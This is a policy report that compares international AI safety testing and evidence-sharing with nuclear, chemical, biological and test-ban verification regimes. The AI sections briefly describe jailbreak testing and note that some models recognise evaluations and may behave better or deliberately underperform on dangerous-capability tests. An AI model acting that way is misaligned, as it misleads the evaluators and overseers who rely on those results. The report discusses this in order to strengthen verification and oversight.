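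A proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) falls between the IPCC's method and the Safety Report's. Experts would draft an annual report for the UN, and an advisory council could review it and add footnotes. If governments sat on the council, a state that rejected a finding could record its objection in a footnote without deleting the finding. Readers could then see which governments disputed which findings. But a report on a contentious subject might collect so many footnotes that officials could find one to support any position.

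### Testing the same model in several countries

Panels mostly review other people's measurements, while the network of AI institutes makes its own. The network's joint tests show how hard it is for laboratories to get the same result.

For the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The tests covered its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented details when answering questions about a text it was given. The exercise was a pilot, intended mainly to find out what joint testing would involve.

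Singapore led a larger joint test in early 2025. Institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers marked the answers.

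The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI marker varied too, so some of the differences between languages could have come from the marking. Suppose the AI marker rates 90 per cent of a model's responses to harmful requests as safe in Japanese and 80 per cent in Kiswahili. If human reviewers rate 88 and 86 per cent as safe, the gap falls from 10 points to 2, which means most of it came from the marking.

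The number of prompts also limits what such a test can show. If 6,000 prompts are spread evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination has 120. A score of 90 per cent on 120 prompts has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so two careful laboratories using different prompts could easily report 87 and 93 per cent.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and Britain led tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institutes used both open-weight and closed models. They focused on problems with the tests and did not try to rank the models.

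Test results for agents are harder to compare because an agent takes many steps, and a small difference early on can change all the later ones. If one laboratory gives an agent 20 attempts at breaking into a computer and another gives it five, the first may report that the model is dangerous and the second that it is harmless, even though both report their results accurately.

These exercises suggest that laboratories can get comparable answers only if they agree beforehand on the translations, settings and marking rules. This took effort even among institutes on good terms. No Chinese or Russian institute took part, but if the model is downloadable, a Chinese laboratory can repeat the test on its own computers without anyone's permission. Being able to repeat the test may make the results more credible than membership of the network would.

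### Dependence on the companies

Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. The UN Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data those companies choose to share. Assurance that the models are safe therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill".

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of relying on the same evidence it warns about, including benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast agents are improving. Their criticism is fair for results that companies produced themselves, but the estimate came from METR, a non-profit that is not a developer. The useful part of their proposal is that a panel should state the source of each important figure and explain how it allowed for that source's interests. For example, a company's report that its model failed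 a safety test deserves more weight than its report that the model passed.

The panel discusses several ways to reduce this dependence. One is to require independent testing, as governments do for medicines and aircraft. This would stop a company from testing only what it expects to pass, but the requirement needs a law in the country where the company operates, and an international panel cannot pass one.

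Evaluators could also have **deeper access** to models. Researchers are developing tools that examine a model's internal calculations for signs of dishonesty, but evaluators cannot use these tools if they can reach the model only through a chat window. Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the firm. A rival government would still have to trust the evaluators, whom the company usually chooses.

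Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers in training. But if a British institute keeps its questions secret, a Chinese one cannot check whether they are fair. Each side could write half of the questions and reveal them only after the test, though both would then need to write new ones for the next model.

Evidence can also come from real use. Companies could share anonymised figures on how people use their models, and report serious incidents as airlines do. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents. However, the industry has no common standard for sharing usage data while protecting privacy, and once people have downloaded a model, nobody can observe how they use it.

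Even with better access, test results could mislead, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, so two laboratories could follow the same method and get the same falsely reassuring result.

### What outside evidence can establish

Without inspections, experts can still show what a downloadable model can do, how its safeguards fail and how fast published results are improving. Laboratories can confirm that they have the same model file, and any government with enough computers can repeat the work.

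Models that people can use only over the internet are harder to check. Institutes in Seoul and Ottawa can send such a model the same questions, but the company may update it between the two tests or give testers a different version. If the results differ, the institutes need the company's help to find out why.

Outside experts cannot establish what unreleased models a company has. They may learn of a powerful internal model through its developer, a whistleblower or an accident, but learning of none does not show that none exists. Tests of public models also cannot show whether a government has given notice of every large training run.

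The Hugging Face break-in became known because it affected a second company. The UN panel could judge what the known facts implied about training and safeguards, but it had no power to demand OpenAI's internal records. If the agents had caused damage only inside OpenAI's own systems, the panel might have had nothing to assess.

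## How do nuclear inspectors check a country, and how well has it worked?

Unlike the UN's AI panel, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter the places they report on, measure what is there and take samples. The IAEA's methods work well on nuclear material that governments have declared. They have been much less reliable at finding hidden material, and other governments have sometimes failed to act on what the inspectors found.

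Nuclear safeguards concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because a weapon needs at least one of them, and they are the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 4 or 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel.

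### From declaration to inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare each plant with its drawings, because an undeclared pipe could carry material away. The operator then records all nuclear material that enters or leaves, and the government reports the totals to the IAEA.

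About once a year the operator also counts all the nuclear material in the plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the count finds 517 kg, the IAEA calls the missing 3 kg "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be residue in the pipes or a measurement error.

Measurement errors hardly matter in a small store of plutonium. But a large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year, and a 1 per cent error in that total is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Accounting alone cannot show whether someone has taken 8 kg from a plant of that size.

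Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. After measuring a container's contents, inspectors close it with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving signs. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in places such as the pools that hold used fuel. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is broken, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened in the meantime.

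During an inspection, the operator provides a list of containers and the inspectors choose some at random. They weigh the chosen containers and use radiation detectors to estimate the uranium's enrichment through the container wall. They also send a few small samples to a laboratory for more exact measurement.

### How much material, and how soon?

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017), a set of training slides, says this amount includes material lost during manufacture. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to notice that a significant quantity has gone missing. The IAEA (2022) publishes both in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

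| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the assumptions that the state already has the necessary facilities and has made and tested every other component. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

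Both numbers are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a modern design may need less. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check might come too late to prevent a weapon. The check would still reveal that plutonium was missing, which is some deterrent to a government that wants time to build several weapons.

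### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they use a formula to choose how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds N containers, and the operator has replaced the contents of d of them with something harmless. Inspectors pick n containers at random, measure them, and will notice any that have been falsified.

Inspectors who check n of N containers leave N − n unchecked, so the chance that a particular falsified container escapes is (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. The chance that a second one also escapes is slightly lower, because the first is already one of the unchecked containers. If we ignore that small difference, the chance that all d falsified containers escape is (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>.

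Let β be the chance of missing all of them that the IAEA is willing to accept. Then:

(1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup> = β

1 − n/N = β<sup>1/d</sup>

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

In a store of 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, an operator who wants 8 kg must empty ten, so d is 10. If the IAEA accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing all ten, β is 0.1 and β<sup>1/10</sup> is about 0.7943. The formula gives 200 × 0.2057, or 41.1, which inspectors round up to 42 containers. If the operator leaves the ten emptied containers in place and inspectors draw a fresh sample at the next visit, the chance of missing all ten both times falls to about 1 per cent.

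The exact calculation gives a sample size of 41. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr examine the difference between the exact and approximate methods for the IAEA, where they both work.

The number of containers inspectors must check depends heavily on how much each one holds. If each held 8 kg, the operator would need to empty only one, so inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200 for the same assurance.

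An operator could also take half the plutonium from each of 20 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 22 containers, but a quick test for the presence of plutonium would not reveal that half was missing. The IAEA therefore plans for three kinds of cheating (emptying containers, partly emptying them, and taking tiny amounts from many) and uses more precise instruments for the smaller losses.

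The formula assumes that every container holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* investigates this simplification. If some containers hold more than others, a thief can take from the fullest first and falsify fewer of them, so the sample may be too small to detect the theft.

The most important limit of random sampling is that it covers only the N containers on the operator's list, so it can't find a container in an undeclared building.

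### Searching for what a state left out

Inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work partly by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Enrichment and reprocessing release particles too small to see, which settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean away. A laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a single particle. A highly enriched particle in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel needs an explanation, which may be innocent, since particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

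A state that accepts the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997, must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, but it must still let them answer the question they came to investigate.

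Each year the IAEA combines inspection results with satellite images, trade data and published research to draw a conclusion about each state as a whole. At the end of 2024, 137 states with comprehensive agreements also had the Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA drew its stronger conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61, it drew a weaker conclusion that covered only the material they had declared.

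The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about some states that have very little nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement, because that form gives inspectors too little access. It is reasonable for the IAEA to admit this, but it means that a state can belong to the system without anyone having checked it.

### What happened when the Board found a breach

The table gives the main decisions of the IAEA's Board of Governors in four cases, and the UN Security Council's response to each.

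| State | Board's decision | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Found in non-compliance, July 1991 | Condemned Iraq and demanded full disclosure; inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | Found in non-compliance and reported, April 1993: 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions | Asked it to comply; no sanctions until 2006 |
| Syria | Found in non-compliance and reported, June 2011: 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions | No resolution |
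| Iran | Reported, February 2006: 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Iran | Reported again, September 2026: 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions | Met in October; no new measures by late November |

### Failures to detect: Iraq and Syria

Iraq had declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited regularly during the 1980s and correctly found nothing missing. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors could not in practice enter those buildings, because the IAEA limited its routine work to what a state had declared.

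After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and they had help from American satellite images and an Iraqi defector. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away huge magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within weeks. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards had missed it and might not have found it for years. That failure led directly to wider use of environmental sampling and to the Additional Protocol.

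A decade later, the inspectors correctly assessed Iraq's nuclear programme when several governments did not. The IAEA returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence, carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, and reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It also established that letters about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards found no revived programme either.

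Syria had declared only a small research reactor near Damascus. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert at Dair Alzour, and the United States gave the IAEA its intelligence about the building seven months later. Inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them. They still found particles of processed uranium that matched nothing Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely, and refused further access.

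In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor. It had missed the building before Israel attacked it, and the attack had destroyed most of the evidence. The Security Council failed to act on the IAEA's finding, mainly because Russia and China objected. Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has been more cooperative. In August 2026 Syria and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to settle the remaining questions, according to Hadawe's *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (2026), from Syria's state news agency.

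### A failure to act: North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant within months. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportions of the two show when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. North Korea had probably separated more than it admitted, though the samples could not show how much.

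American satellite images showed two sites in North Korea that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. Its agreements with states had always allowed such inspections, but it had never before used that power against a government's wishes. North Korea refused, then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, and left further steps to negotiation. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its known plutonium plants, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

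Stronger action by the Security Council in 1993 might not have stopped North Korea, and it could have provoked a war. The freeze did hold back plutonium production for eight years. Still, a lack of warning does not explain why the Council didn't do more.

### Iran before the 2025 attacks

Iran hid its uranium enrichment work for about 18 years. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment. Many of the particles had arrived on used centrifuge parts from Pakistan, as Iran claimed. But Iran also admitted enriching small amounts of uranium without declaring them.

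The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It had waited while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how the 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions and how they returned in 2025.

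The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors unusually good access. They confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits until the United States withdrew in 2018, and afterwards they reported each time Iran exceeded one. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, so the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, though inspectors could still measure the declared uranium.

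In June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The Jerusalem Post explains that Iran had not accounted for uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent just before the attacks. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

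After June 2025, Iran allowed inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once but not into the bombed ones, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that all field verification in Iran had stopped that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors returned in September to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, the only place in Iran they inspected that quarter.

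Inspectors learn little from a country's declaration of a plant until they can visit it. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing of Iran began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

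The Board acted slowly at first. On 10 June 2026 it demanded that Iran grant access and account for the uranium, but it did not involve the Security Council (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). It reported Iran to the Council three months later, over the opposition of Russia, China and Niger.

Eight days after that, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. The extension received 11 votes in favour, with two abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia argued that the Council's authority over the matter had expired in October 2025. China blamed the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the two rounds of attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto,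 this time on Iran* (2026). The Council discussed the Board's report in October, but Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

In November, Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It nevertheless promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented a visit and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

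Iran has a real security concern, because if it tells inspectors where its uranium is, the countries that bombed Iran might find out too. But its safeguards agreement has no exemption for wartime, and the secrecy Iran wants for protection would hide a weapons programme equally well. Until 2025 the IAEA mostly knew what Iran was enriching, and the difficulty was getting governments to agree on a response. Now the IAEA also has difficulty detecting Iran's nuclear activity.

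### Why governments believe the inspectors

Much of the IAEA's credibility comes from work that others can check. Its sampling formula, model agreements and "significant quantities" (roughly the amounts of nuclear material needed to make a bomb) are public, so a government can tell whether inspectors treat it like other countries. New inspectors train for months before they work in the field.

The IAEA tests samples at its own laboratories near Vienna and also sends samples to laboratories in countries including the United States, Russia, France and Japan. It labels the samples with codes so the analysts don't know which country they came from. If an American and a Russian laboratory find the same particles, an inspected state will struggle to dismiss the result as propaganda.

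Intelligence from members is useful, but it can damage the IAEA's credibility. The agency has no spies and would probably have missed some secret sites without tips. But a tip can be false, as with the forged letters about Niger, and a government may share one only when it suits that government, as with the American delay over Syria. The agency can best protect itself by treating intelligence as a reason to look and basing its findings on its own evidence. It did so in Iran, where inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse that Israel had publicly named in 2018.

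Inspected states also worry about where the information inspectors collect ends up. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran's ambassador had already pointed out that the 2025 attacks began the day after the Board's vote (Najafi (2026), in *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*). The timing does not show that the IAEA helped the attackers, but it may make other governments more cautious about what they let inspectors see.

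Governments can also limit access more quietly by rejecting individual inspectors, which they may do without giving a reason. In 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors. The IAEA could send replacements, but they knew the plants less well.

Funding is a constant difficulty for the IAEA. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, with no increase for inflation (IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*). Roughly a third of the regular budget usually pays for safeguards, and the rest covers work such as reactor safety and medical uses of radiation. Only around 300 of the IAEA's about 2,500 staff are safeguards inspectors.

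IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. The number of field verifications was slightly lower than in 2024, for which Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives a figure of more than 3,000.

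The IAEA has acknowledged that safeguards funding has not kept pace with demand. Cameras that send their data to Vienna save inspectors some trips, and voluntary contributions pay for some of the equipment. But donors can usually choose what their money is for, so relying on a few rich members could make the IAEA look less impartial to the states it inspects.

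## What do chemical, biological, missile and test-ban treaties add?

Other arms treaties assign verification differently than nuclear safeguards do. American and Soviet officers inspected each other's missiles, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical factories. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. The ban on nuclear tests has a working worldwide network of sensors, although the treaty is still not in force.

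### Missile inspectors from the other side

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, while each other's inspectors watched. START I and New START limited weapons with longer ranges.

| Treaty | In force | Limits on each side | Yearly inspection quota | Resident inspectors |
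|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 20 for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five; none after 2001 | Up to 30 at one factory in each country, until 2001 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads; 1,600 missiles and bombers | 15 to check data and 10 to count warheads, plus other types | Up to 30 at a monitored missile factory |
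| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 18 | None |

The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived near the factory and could check every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. New START dropped this arrangement, which Wasil and colleagues think may reflect its cost and the greater trust between the two countries by then.

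Inspections worked because the United States and Russia had already exchanged detailed data. Under New START, each country updated its lists of missiles, bombers and bases every six months and reported movements between updates. They had sent more than 25,000 of these reports by 2023. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened it but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty.

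Disputes under START I went to a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met in private and decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues found that this settled the disputes. The treaty ran its full term, until 2009.

The other two treaties, the INF Treaty and New START, broke down. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Inspections under the treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence, which other governments could not easily check. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits,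 but neither could inspect the other. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Chemical factories and trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and requires members to destroy any chemical weapons they have. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). These stockpiles totalled about 72,000 tonnes.

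Preventing new weapons is harder because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention therefore lists chemicals in three groups, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to industrial chemicals such as phosgene. Companies tell their governments what they make, and the governments report it to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants, compare the equipment and records with what was reported, and look for signs of banned production.

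The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in 2025 and 241 in 2027. Nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so even at the higher rate the average plant would wait about 20 years between visits. Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals get visits far more often.

Chemical companies did not want foreign inspectors to learn their recipes, so the negotiators provided for managed access. As under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a host may restrict what inspectors see if it makes every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way. The host can remove private papers, cover a control panel or switch off computers. In a building with 50 similar rooms, it can let inspectors choose a few at random. It can also insist that their instruments report only whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors do not learn what else is in a sample.

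Managed access gives a guilty host some room to hide things. But if a host keeps refusing access without offering an alternative, the inspectors will report it, and other members can draw their own conclusions.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, and the accused member has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. Because stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, eleven council members can protect it by not voting against it.

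No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because the process is slow. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. These delays can total five days, which is long enough to empty a small laboratory, although inspectors can watch the exits for some of that time. If they find nothing, the accused has a clean report and the accuser looks reckless. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence sources and might face a retaliatory inspection at home.

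Members have also had gentler methods. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, describes how it dealt with earlier lapses through informal questions, technical help and deadlines, which he thinks worked well until the war in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack. An inspection would have been more clearly lawful than the bombing, but the Syrian government would have had several days to move whatever it wanted to hide.

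The OPCW's own staff cannot demand access to a suspected site unless a member asks, as FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, points out. In November 2025 the OPCW's director-general told members that his staff were following reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, but that nobody had made a sufficiently substantiated request for them to do more.

The wording of a state's request can also limit what gets investigated. Ukraine sent the OPCW grenade and soil samples from the front line, and two laboratories working separately found CS, a riot-control gas that the convention forbids in war. Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemical, so the OPCW did not investigate who had used it.

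### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW verified that other countries had destroyed them. It also verified the destruction of the facilities.

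The declaration was false. Inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in it, and from 2014 they raised 26 issues with the Syrian government. The attacks also continued. A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the government for several of them, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. OPCW members then voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. They could do this because no country has a veto in the OPCW.

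In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and correct its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The OPCW had never before punished a member this way, according to Newsday (2026).

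Syria's punishment was mild. Abdulghany (2026), of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explains that Syria could no longer vote, sit on the council or hold office, but could still attend meetings. Its duties under the convention stayed the same. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

Syria's behaviour changed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into sites and handed over dozens of boxes of documents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 undeclared places may have been part of the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. At one location, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared,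 and the Syrian army was investigating.

These discoveries confirmed the inspectors' reports, made for more than a decade, that the declaration was incomplete. But the inspectors could not find most of what was missing while the government was working against them.

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration, and on 9 July the council restored its rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) notes that the 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first. In November 2025, however, members allowed the council to consider partial progress. This exception was reasonable because punishing a government that was opening its sites would have given it less reason to continue. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq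 Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Much of the money for the remaining work has to come from voluntary contributions.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

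The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty from the start. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on turning plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. By some estimates, the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

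In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Because other governments had no right to visit Sverdlovsk, they had argued about the cause of the outbreak for 13 years.

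From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

American officials had two main objections to the protocol. They thought it would catch few cheats, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small weapons programme fits inside an ordinary building. They also feared that visits would expose American biodefence research and drug companies' secrets. Supporters replied that managed access already protected chemical companies, and that visits would make a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide. The protocol would probably have been poor at detecting a small laboratory, but it might still have helped in a case like Sverdlovsk,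 where investigators knew from the outbreak where to look.

### Sensors for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and about 90% are ready. Some detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases.

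An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock slipping along a fault. The two produce different mixtures of seismic waves, so analysts can usually tell them apart. They cannot tell from the waves whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, but they can confirm it was nuclear if radioactive gas leaks out and the wind carries it to a monitoring station.

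North Korea's six tests gave the network its hardest practical trial so far.

| Test | Magnitude measured by the network | Radioactive gas the network linked to the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada, about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | No |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan, 55 days later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | None conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | No |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | None conclusive |

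The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The first probably had a yield below one kiloton, which is about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's, and the network was little more than half built at the time. In 2013 member states received the first data just over an hour after the test, before North Korea announced it. The radioactive evidence was much patchier. North Korea made detection easier by using one known site and announcing every test.

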